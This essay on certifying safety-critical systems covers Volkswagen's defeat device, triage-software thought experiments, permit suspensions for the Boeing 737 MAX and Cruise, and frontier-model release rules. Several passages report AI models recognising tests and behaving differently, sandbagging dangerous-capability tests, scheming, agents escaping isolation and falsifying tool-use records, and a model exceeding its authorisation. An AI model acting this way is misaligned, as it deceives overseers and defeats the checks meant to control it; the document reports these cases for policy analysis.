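In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. To get a car approved, a manufacturer had to show that the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, stayed below a limit during a fixed driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

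The certificates were wrong because the laboratory test was poor evidence of what the cars emitted in use. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly and would have got the same result if they had repeated the test. The written criterion wasn't to blame either, since American law already banned devices that defeat emissions controls.

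Suppose the worse kind of system in the triage example, which errs on one patient in 1,000, uses the same trick and makes no errors on records it recognises as tests. It always passes, while a system of the better kind, which doesn't use the trick, passes about 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, a pass lowers the probability of having the better kind from 50 per cent to just under 48. Using 10,000 cases and allowing three errors doesn't help, because the worse kind still always passes and the better kind passes 98 per cent of the time.

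Large language models can learn to detect when they are being tested without anyone programming them to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote deliberately. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures it using 413 records of models under test and 333 records of real use. It shows the records to 12 models and asks questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally.

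The reported score is roughly how often a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses will score 0.5 and a perfect one will score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. *The Open-Box Fallacy* reports that on an older benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

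These scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations came from which AI model had taken part, so the models doing the rating were reacting partly to writing style. The scores also measure only whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, and a model might have this ability without using it to change its behaviour.

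Some models bring up being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

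The most direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its results comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Someone who saw only the 0.4 per cent figure might therefore expect better behaviour than users would get.

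Later studies are less alarming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on what it does, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect of this awareness probably depends on the model and on what is at stake in the test, so a certifier would have to measure it for each model instead of assuming that awareness either ruins a test or makes no difference.

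A model's awareness that it is being tested can also produce a false refusal. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no real consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which would produce a false pass.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. This seems the right decision. A certification scheme that allows only a pass or a fail would have forced the evaluator to claim more than it knew.

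Examiners usually work from a record of what a system did, and that record can be false too. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, reported on a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had run in July. According to Depp, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed contained false records of the agents' use of software tools.

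Depp, who opposes government licensing of AI, says the report does not show that AI is about to escape human control. The main model was an internal research system. The investigation covered about 1,300 long transcripts, far more than the investigators could read closely, so they relied heavily on other AI agents that sometimes proved unreliable. The practical lesson for certifiers is to store their records where the system under test can't change them, so that they at least have accurate measurements, as the laboratories that tested Volkswagen's exhaust did.

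### Updates and new uses

An honest test can also go out of date when the developer updates the software. *The Open-Box Fallacy* gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company withdrew in April 2025 after releasing it to users. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and evidence about the previous version gave no indication of this fault.

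A hospital can cause a similar problem without changing the software. Suppose it bought the triage system to decide who sees a doctor first, and later uses it for what seems a closely related task, deciding who can go home. Nobody tested the system for that decision, and an error may now leave a sick patient with no doctor rather than make a patient wait an extra hour.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* cites evidence that an AI's skill at one task can be a poor predictor of its skill at a similar one. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved speed and quality on many tasks. On a complex task that looked similar but was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't. The paper concludes that authorities should authorise particular uses of a model, not the model in general. The triage system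 would then need separate evidence for its use in sending patients home.

People adapt to the software as well. In the first month, nurses may check every ranking, but after a year without a visible mistake they may check very few. More of the software's errors then reach patients even though its error rate hasn't changed, so a test of the software alone wouldn't reveal the increase.

Requiring a full new assessment after every change would prevent many of these false passes, but it would also cause a new kind of false refusal. If a developer finds that its system overlooks sepsis in elderly patients and corrects the fault, hospitals may have to keep using the faulty version until a certifier has tested the corrected one. In 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes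 and how it will test them, and once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for changes the manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining the triage system each year on data from recent patients, but it can't cover an effect that nobody anticipated, like the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

### Hiding the questions

Certifiers can respond to memorised answers by keeping the test cases secret or writing new ones for each applicant. OpenAI recommends benchmarks with privately written tasks for this reason. Unseen cases needn't make the outcome much less predictable. People who take a driving test know what skills they must show, though not which roads the examiner will choose. Similarly, a triage certifier could publish the criterion, the number of cases and how it selects patients, and keep only the patients' records secret.

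Keeping a test secret also hides its errors, though. An outside programmer could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. A developer denied a certificate for failing a secret triage test can't show that it failed because of a doctor's mistake in the answer key. The certifier could reduce this problem by publishing each set of cases after its last use, with patients' identifying details removed. It would then need new cases for the next applicant and would have to pay doctors to agree on the right answers.

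New cases also don't stop a system from recognising that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software could recognise a test without knowing anything about the particular laboratory. To prevent this, tests have to resemble ordinary use. Li and colleagues' method can help because it also measures how easily models recognise a particular set of tests, so testers could use it to find and rewrite the ones that are easiest to recognise.

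Since 2017, the European Union has tested the emissions of new car models on public roads as well as in laboratories. Road tests are more realistic, but traffic, hills and weather vary from one drive to the next, so a manufacturer can't know the exact result beforehand. Partly to be fair to manufacturers, the rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

### Letting an examiner refuse

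An open-ended safety clause, like the American aviation rule against unsafe features, is a response to bad criteria. It allows an examiner to reject the triage system that classifies almost everyone as urgent, even if nobody thought to forbid this. But it also exposes applicants to the errors of judgment that Schauer warns about.

The earlier example of 100 triage systems can show when it is worth letting an examiner refuse systems that pass the test. The test wrongly passed about seven systems and wrongly refused about eight, a total of about 15 mistakes. Suppose the examiner stops four of the seven unsafe systems but also six of the 72 safe ones that passed. There are now about 17 mistakes, so the test alone does better if we only count mistakes.

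Schauer thinks we should also consider how much harm each mistake does, and doing so can reverse the answer. At a hospital whose nurses make 28 dangerous errors a year, an unsafe system adds 72 errors and a safe one prevents 18. If each system the examiner stops would have gone to one such hospital, stopping four unsafe systems prevents 288 errors and stopping six safe ones causes 108, for a net reduction of 180. The power to refuse is then worth having as long as the examiner stops fewer than four safe systems for every unsafe one. But if the nurses make 50 errors a year, the same examiner prevents 200 errors and causes 240, so patients would be better off if the examiner had no power to refuse.

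Applicants lose some predictability, but a regulator can limit the loss. Schauer thinks American judges mostly treat rules as strong presumptions, following them unless a brief look at the wider circumstances reveals a very good reason not to. An examiner could likewise certify any system that passes unless an obvious danger comes up. The regulator could also require the examiner to name the danger, as American aviation law does.

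An examiner should probably need stronger evidence to excuse a failure than to question a pass. Excusing failures would correct some false refusals, and Schauer observes that an official who admits a guide dog despite a no-dogs rule seems to claim less authority than one who extends the rule to bears. In safety certification, however, excusing a failure can be the more dangerous kind of exception, because it allows a system that failed its test to be used on patients.

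*The Open-Box Fallacy* would give institutions more discretion than this. It proposes six requirements, including independent checking, monitoring and a way for affected people to appeal. Failing any of them would block a deployment, but meeting them all would only allow an institution to consider it. In Feinberg's terms, they are eligibility conditions. A requirement counts as met if the necessary arrangements exist and are adequately documented. Some discretion after that point seems sensible, because a developer might meet all six without being especially safe.

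### Making the developer argue its case

A developer can present a safety case, like those California requires for driverless cars, instead of meeting a fixed list of criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The triage developer might claim that its system is safe for adults at city hospitals. It would have to support this with smaller claims, each with its own evidence, for instance that the system recognises heart attacks, that the test patients resemble the hospitals' own, and that nurses will notice when the software fails.

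A safety case has the advantage of making the developer defend assumptions that go unexamined in a fixed test. The developer must explain why its criterion is a good guide to safety, why the test results should hold on a busy night and, if its system can recognise a test, why the results are still informative. A good safety case could also prevent a safe system from being refused certification, because a developer with an unusual design can show that it is safe in a way the rule-makers didn't foresee.

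The party that wants approval also writes the safety case, the argument that its system is safe. Britain has long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and some have failed badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

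A developer may also have reasons to leave weaknesses out of its safety case. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that documenting a system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors, regulators and people who might sue the company. A developer that discloses that its triage system is poor with small children is being more honest than one that doesn't mention them, but the disclosure may harm it. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring every applicant to address the same list of known dangers.

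Safety cases make certification less predictable for applicants than secret questions or a limited power to refuse, because a developer can't know what argument will convince an assessor. Small companies would find that risk harder to bear. Requiring a fixed test as well as a safety case would at least let developers know the minimum and give assessors some evidence that doesn't depend on how well the developer writes.

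### Watching the system at work

Monitoring tracks how the system performs on real patients, so it can catch problems caused by a bad criterion, a faulty test or a later update. Depp argues that continuous monitoring and correction should replace a final safety exam. Developers still have much to learn about monitoring. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review that found that only 9 per cent of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a study to follow the device's performance after it went on sale.

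Fairly simple monitoring could be effective for triage. At a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, the worse kind of system makes about eight dangerous errors a month and the better kind makes fewer than one. If errors are independent, suspending the system after five dangerous errors in any calendar month would stop the worse kind in its first month about 92 per cent of the time, but interrupt the better kind in only about 2 per cent of years. The original test on 1,000 cases stopped the worse kind only 63 per cent of the time.

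This depends on people noticing the errors. If nurses notice only half of them, the chance of stopping the worse kind in the first month falls to about 40 per cent. A patient whom the system wrongly sends to the back of the queue may go home and die without anyone connecting the death with the software. The hospital could look for such cases by having a doctor review a random sample of patients the system rated as not urgent.

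Monitoring also finds errors only after they have put patients at risk, so it can't replace a test before use when a single error could be catastrophic. It can't correct false refusals either, though a small supervised trial could give some evidence about them. The hospital might let a refused system rank patients while nurses continue to make the decisions, then compare its rankings with their decisions.

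Monitoring makes a developer's permission to deploy less secure, because that permission depends on what happens after certification. But developers can still know the conditions in advance if the regulator publishes the trigger for suspension. If the trigger is "five dangerous errors in a month", a developer knows what standard to meet and can estimate its chance of being suspended through bad luck. A rule that allowed suspension "whenever concerns arise" would be less useful to developers, and perhaps to patients too, since a hospital might argue for months about whether its concerns were serious enough.

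## What is owed when a certified system turns out to be unsafe

Suppose the regulator has published no rule for when a triage system's certificate will be suspended. A system passes its 1,000 test cases, and 50 hospitals buy it. A year later, doctors reviewing patients' records find that it makes ten times as many dangerous errors as the agreed limit allows. The regulator wants hospitals to stop using it. The developer, which has cheated nobody, replies that it holds a valid certificate.

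Feinberg thought that entitlement usually prevails when it conflicts with desert. But this system can injure people in a way that a trophy given to the wrong person can't, because it sends people with heart attacks to the back of the queue.

### The developer's argument

The developer could put its case in four premises:

1. It met the published conditions.
2. The authority had promised permission to whoever met them.
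3. It invested its money and time in reliance on that promise.
4. Breaking a promise on which someone has relied wrongs them.

On one argument, the regulator would wrong the developer by withdrawing permission to deploy the system. Like Rawls's point about legitimate expectations, this argument doesn't depend on whether the system is any good. But patients made no bargain with the developer, so we should also test each premise against their claims.

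The first premise is true here. It would be false if the developer had trained the system on leaked test cases.

The second premise is true if the authority promised permission to start selling. But the developer needs a stronger promise, that the permission would last whatever anyone later learned about the system, and regulators rarely promise that. Patients could add that no regulator has the right to promise it, just as a man has no right to promise a friend the use of his neighbour's car. That objection goes a little too far, since governments license cars and medicines that will certainly injure some people, and patients also benefit from faster sorting. But the public accepted at most one dangerous error in 10,000 patients, and the developer wants to keep selling a system that makes ten.

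As for the third premise, the developer wasn't the only one to rely on the certificate. Hospitals reorganised their emergency departments around the system, and patients trusted the hospitals. The developer's losses are mostly financial, and money can make up for two years of wasted wages but not for a patient's death. Reliance is therefore a better argument for compensating the developer than for leaving its system in use.

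The fourth premise leaves out cases where someone can rightly override another person's claim. In Feinberg's 1978 example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but should still pay for the furniture. Similarly, even if the developer had an unconditional right to sell, the regulator could be justified in stopping the sale, and the developer would then have a claim to compensation.

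### Permission with conditions attached

The regulator may have a simpler reply, which is that it isn't breaking any promise. For example, a library might let a borrower keep a book for three weeks unless another reader reserves it. If someone reserves it after one week, the borrower has to return it and has no grounds for complaint. Philosophers and lawyers call this kind of entitlement defeasible, meaning it holds until stated grounds for suspending or withdrawing it arise.

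Regulators commonly keep the power to order corrections or withdraw a safety permit after issuing it. Under federal aviation regulations (eCFR), the holder of an aircraft's type certificate must report certain failures, including engine failures, within 24 hours of determining that they happened. If an investigation shows that a design defect makes the aircraft unsafe, the manufacturer must send the FAA the data it needs to order a correction. A company therefore knows when it accepts a type certificate that such orders may follow. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* likewise makes a permit for driverless vehicles valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up.

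A regulator could easily abuse this reply by printing "we may withdraw this certificate at any time, for any reason" on every certificate, so that no developer could complain. But it would make little sense to spend two years building a product to earn such a weak permission. A defeasible entitlement is worth having only if the grounds for withdrawal are limited and connected to the permission's purpose, and the developer can dispute the evidence for them.

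The triage rules in our example state no grounds. The regulator can still argue that one was implicit, because everybody knew the test was meant to keep dangerous systems out of hospitals. In the same way, a promise to meet a friend for lunch lapses if your child falls seriously ill, even if neither of you mentioned that possibility. The argument is persuasive when a system makes ten times as many errors as the limit allows, but much less so when it is only 20 per cent over, which is a good reason to put the grounds in writing.

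### What notice and a hearing cost

Regulators can respect the developer's claim by giving it notice and a chance to answer before they act, but the delay exposes patients to more errors. The worse kind of system makes 100 dangerous errors a year at a hospital where nurses would make 28 without the software, so 30 days' notice leads to about six extra errors. If all 50 hospitals are like this one, the total is about 300.

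The regulator could also be wrong about the system. If the system is good, suspending it for 30 days means that each hospital makes about 1.5 errors the software would have prevented. As calculated earlier, such a hospital should use a system only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be good, so the regulator should suspend the system before investigating once the chance that it is bad exceeds 20 per cent.

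The regulator should therefore sometimes suspend a system that is probably safe. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, about 9 per cent of the certified systems were of the worse kind. Suppose one hospital records four dangerous errors in its first month with a certified system. Four errors are about five and a half times as likely from a system of the worse kind as from one of the better kind, so the probability that the hospital's system is of the worse kind rises to 36 per cent. That is high enough to justify suspending it, even though the developer's system is still probably of the better kind.

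The developer should then get a prompt hearing and see the evidence. The developer might show, for instance, that a nurse typed the wrong age in two of the four cases. With only two errors left, the probability that the system is bad would fall below 1 per cent, and the regulator should lift the suspension. A hearing weeks after the suspension would be too late for a small company with one product.

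It is harder to decide whether the developer should also get money. If its system was sound, it lost sales to protect the public from a danger that didn't exist, and like the owner of the cabin it did nothing wrong. But a regulator that has to pay for its mistakes may wait for more evidence while patients come to harm. Developers can also insure themselves against suspension or include the risk in their prices. A reasonable compromise would be to compensate them only for suspensions that turn out to be mistaken, and to fund this from general taxation instead of the regulator's budget. This would require a much longer test to find out whether the system really was over the limit.

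Patients should get notice too. A hospital that suspends the system can contact people the system recently rated as not urgent, because some of them may still need treatment.

### Licences as property in American law

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property "without due process of law", and courts extend this protection to companies. Whether a developer has a constitutional right to a hearing therefore depends partly on whether its permit counts as property.

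In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court gave this protection to driving licences. Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Georgia suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they deposited the amount claimed, and officials refused to consider whether Bell was to blame. The Court held that a licence can become essential to a person's livelihood once the state has issued it. Since Georgia's scheme depended on liability for accidents, the state had to examine whether Bell was likely to be liable before suspending his licence. The Court added that, except in emergencies, the hearing must come before the suspension.

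A year later, *Board of Regents v. Roth* limited the kinds of benefit that count as property. David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a state university in Wisconsin. The university declined to rehire him and gave no reason. The Court held that he needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job, and that wanting or expecting it wasn't enough. Such claims come from outside the Constitution, for example from state law or a contract. Nothing in Wisconsin law or Roth's contract promised renewal, so the university didn't owe him a hearing.

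A developer whose permit the regulator can withdraw only on stated grounds is in a similar position to Bell. A developer still hoping to get a permit from an official with full discretion is more like Roth. So the wording that determines whether passing a test gives a developer a claim to a permit may also determine whether the developer can demand a hearing.

A legislature cannot avoid hearings by writing into the permit that the holder won't get one, under the Court's reasoning in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The board had dismissed a security guard for failing to disclose a criminal conviction on his application. Because state law protected him from dismissal without cause, the Court held that he was entitled to respond to the charge before he was dismissed, whatever procedure the state preferred. A legislature can choose whether to create an entitlement, but once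 it has created one, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows what a state owes a license holder when waiting for a hearing is risky. New York suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a full hearing because it had reasonable grounds and an interest in honest racing. But the law was unconstitutional as applied to him because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The argument for acting first is stronger for triage software because the risk to patients is more serious than the risk to people who bet on horses.

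These protections belong to the holder of the permit. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), federal officials withdrew a Philadelphia nursing home's certificate, which ended the public funding that paid for many residents' care. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing on the decision, even though they might have to move. Patients who benefit from a triage system would probably have no better claim to a hearing if it were suspended. Due process also gives people who fear a certified system no general power to make a regulator suspend it.

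### Legitimate expectations and Article 82 in Europe

European Union law protects a person whose legitimate expectations rest on precise assurances from an authority. In 1979 a Dutch farmer called Mulder accepted a European Community payment to sell no milk for five years. When he wanted to start again in 1984, he found that new milk quotas depended on how much a farmer had delivered in 1983, when he had delivered none. The Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that the Community couldn't encourage him to stop and then exclude him because he had stopped. In 1992 it held that farmers in his position were entitled to damages. The argument from reliance clearly succeeded here, but Mulder's milk production, unlike an unsafe AI system, didn't endanger anybody.

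Pfizer sold virginiamycin, an antibiotic that the EU allowed farmers to add to animal feed to promote growth. In 1998 the EU withdrew the authorisation because bacteria in animals might become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, although its own scientific committee had not found an immediate danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the withdrawal, ruling that authorities needn't wait for proof of harm as long as the risk is more than hypothetical. It also rejected Pfizer's argument that it could legitimately expect the authorisation to continue.

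*Article 82* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide to the law, covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. When a national authority finds such a risk, it must require the responsible company to take all appropriate measures to remove it. The measures must cover every such system the company has made available in the EU.

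A single error wouldn't make a triage system a risk under Article 82. Article 79, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, takes its definition of risk from a 2019 regulation on product inspections, which requires a product's potential harm to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. If one dangerous error in 10,000 patients is acceptable, Article 82 applies on this ground to a system that makes ten, but not to one that stays within the limit.

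If a system doesn't comply, Article 79 gives the developer at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. For a system that complies but is still unsafe, Article 82 lets the authority choose the deadline and sets no maximum. Compliance may therefore give the developer more time, but it doesn't let the developer keep selling a dangerous product. Article 82 doesn't mention withdrawal or recall, but they are presumably appropriate measures if nothing else would remove the risk.

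The 2019 regulation generally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority issues an order against it. In an emergency, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, much as in *Barry v. Barchi*. The European Commission then consults the company and the countries concerned and decides whether the measure was justified, which gives some protection against a regulator that overreacts. Article 82 does not provide for compensation.

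Patients are in a weaker position. The Act lets anyone complain to the authority about an infringement, but a compliant system doesn't infringe the Act. A worried patient can still write to the authority, which must evaluate a system if there is sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both accidents, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

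Three days after the second crash, the FAA issued an emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), that prohibited American airlines from operating the aircraft and anyone from operating it in US territory. Planes already in the air could complete their journeys. The FAA withdrew permission to use the aircraft normally, but Boeing kept its type certificate. Airlines could still get special permits to move empty planes into storage, and Boeing could get certificates for test flights of a corrected design.

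The evidence was fairly modest. Wreckage from Ethiopia and improved satellite data suggested similarities between the flights, which in the FAA's view justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". According to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*, the agency had previously said it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, while about 40 other countries had already barred the Max 8. When a crash could kill hundreds of people, a possible shared cause seems enough to justify a temporary ban. Companies with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Boeing had little reason to, since it had itself recommended suspending the global fleet of 371 aircraft, while expressing full confidence in them, according to ATW's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*.

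The FAA was much slower after the first crash. It grounded the aircraft 135 days after the Lion Air accident. In November 2018 the agency had ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A US House committee later disclosed an internal analysis from December 2018, in which the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the fault was not corrected. In the agency's defence, that lifetime covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, so the expected number of crashes during a few months of repairs was small. But the FAA was estimating how often pilots would fail to cope with a fault it had only just learned about, and passengers had no say in taking that chance.

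The ban lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020 in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, but American airlines had to make the required changes to each existing plane before flying it again, and pilots had to complete new training.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, which undermines any argument Boeing might have made that it had relied on the certificate. The settlement included about $1.8 billion for airlines, which had relied on the certificate without deceiving anyone, and $500 million for the relatives of people who died.

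### The suspension of Cruise's permits

Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, received approval for driverless taxis in San Francisco in June 2022, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety* (2023). On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) reports that the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

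Twenty-two days later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and for no fixed period (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. Allowing this was sensible, because a human driver could have kept the car still.

One ground for the suspension was that the cars weren't safe for the public. A single accident is weak evidence of how often a car makes mistakes, but this one revealed a design fault. Cruise's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. Every car with that software could do the same, and Cruise recalled 950 of them. The company reported that updated software would have kept the car stationary.

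The other ground was misrepresentation. When officials met Cruise on 3 October, the company didn't tell them about the dragging, and according to the department the video they saw ended before it. They heard about it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another state regulator. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. It concluded that Cruise employees had tried to show the whole video but had internet problems, and it found no proof that anyone intended to mislead officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no officials, and Stanford CIS (2024) noted that the firm's review of documents was still unfinished.

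*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, makes the firm's conclusion harder to accept. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false accident record that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission involved the same omission on the same day as the meeting with the California department, though it didn't concern the meeting itself.

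The department cared about Cruise's honesty because it depended on the company for evidence that any repair had worked. It therefore asked Cruise to explain why the company hadn't shared complete data, as well as what had caused the accident and how the company had tested its changes.

Under *Section 228.20* of the California Code of Regulations as it then stood, manufacturers normally got 30 days' written notice of a suspension, but the department could act immediately on either of the grounds it used against Cruise. *Section 228.22* let Cruise request a hearing within five days, and the department then had to hold it within 21 days. The suspension would continue in the meantime, and Cruise would have to show why it should end. Cruise's executives had asked for one more day of discussions, but they received the order at 10:28 a.m. on 24 October, at the same time as the public. Refusing the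 extra day after 22 days seems a little harsh, but the company had no right to it.

After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in all its markets and cut its workforce by 24 per cent that December. A year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California. A legally temporary suspension can therefore end a business, which is a good reason for prompt hearings and clear conditions for reinstatement. But Cruise was to blame for much of this, and the pedestrian had accepted none of the risk. San Francisco had objected before the accident and asked the state to require that driverless cars meet safety requirements before it authorised their expansion in the city, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

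California's newer rules give an honest manufacturer somewhat more protection. The California DMV now generally needs an "imminent hazard" or an open federal recall to suspend a permit immediately because of how the vehicles perform. If it finds only an unreasonable risk, it must give 30 days' notice, during which people on the road remain exposed to that risk. The department can still suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

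## Whether the most capable models should have to pass before release

Cruise needed a permit before its driverless taxis could carry passengers. As of early December 2026, companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, didn't need one to release a model in the United States or the European Union. The law required many of them to publish safety plans or report incidents, but no law required them to pass a test before release.

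### What developers have to do now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary testing scheme, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permitting requirements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September. Customers therefore couldn't look up what the government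 tested for or what it counted as a good result.

Later in September, six technology companies signed an AI safety accord with the president. The accord is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The auditor may object to a release but will have no legal power to stop it.

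Several states impose binding duties on AI developers. Tam explains in *United States* that a California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers disclose their safety frameworks and tell the authorities about critical incidents. In New York, the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, but a company can release a new model between audits. California's SB 813 adds only voluntary audits.

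Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". As Depp summarises it, their developers must evaluate the models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. A developer that does all this can release its model without waiting for approval. The European Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

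American practice may be stricter than American law. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was deciding which companies could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, saying that a bill requiring approval before release would formalise the administration's "current approach". If this is right, developers already need permission but have no published conditions for getting it. But CNBC relied on two unnamed people, who described control over access to restricted models, not a general power over releases.

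### Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and researchers at Amazon bypassed one of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's account, reported by the South African news site TechCentral, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then placed Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which governments designed for physical goods. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

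Anthropic objected that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. If so, the suspension denied customers a useful product for 19 days but withheld little from attackers. The government could reply that a danger doesn't become acceptable because several companies' models pose it, but that would be a reason to restrict the rivals too.

Anthropic had a liberty to sell Fable 5, since no law required a permit, but it had no immunity against the government's order. There was no published test it could pass to get the model back, and the company said there were no rules, protocol or playbook for the negotiations. A required test could have helped, because a developer that has passed can ask officials what has changed since. But TechCentral points out that a new testing body wouldn't take away the government's export-control powers, so a determined administration could still ignore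 the result.

OpenAI withheld a model without any such order. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

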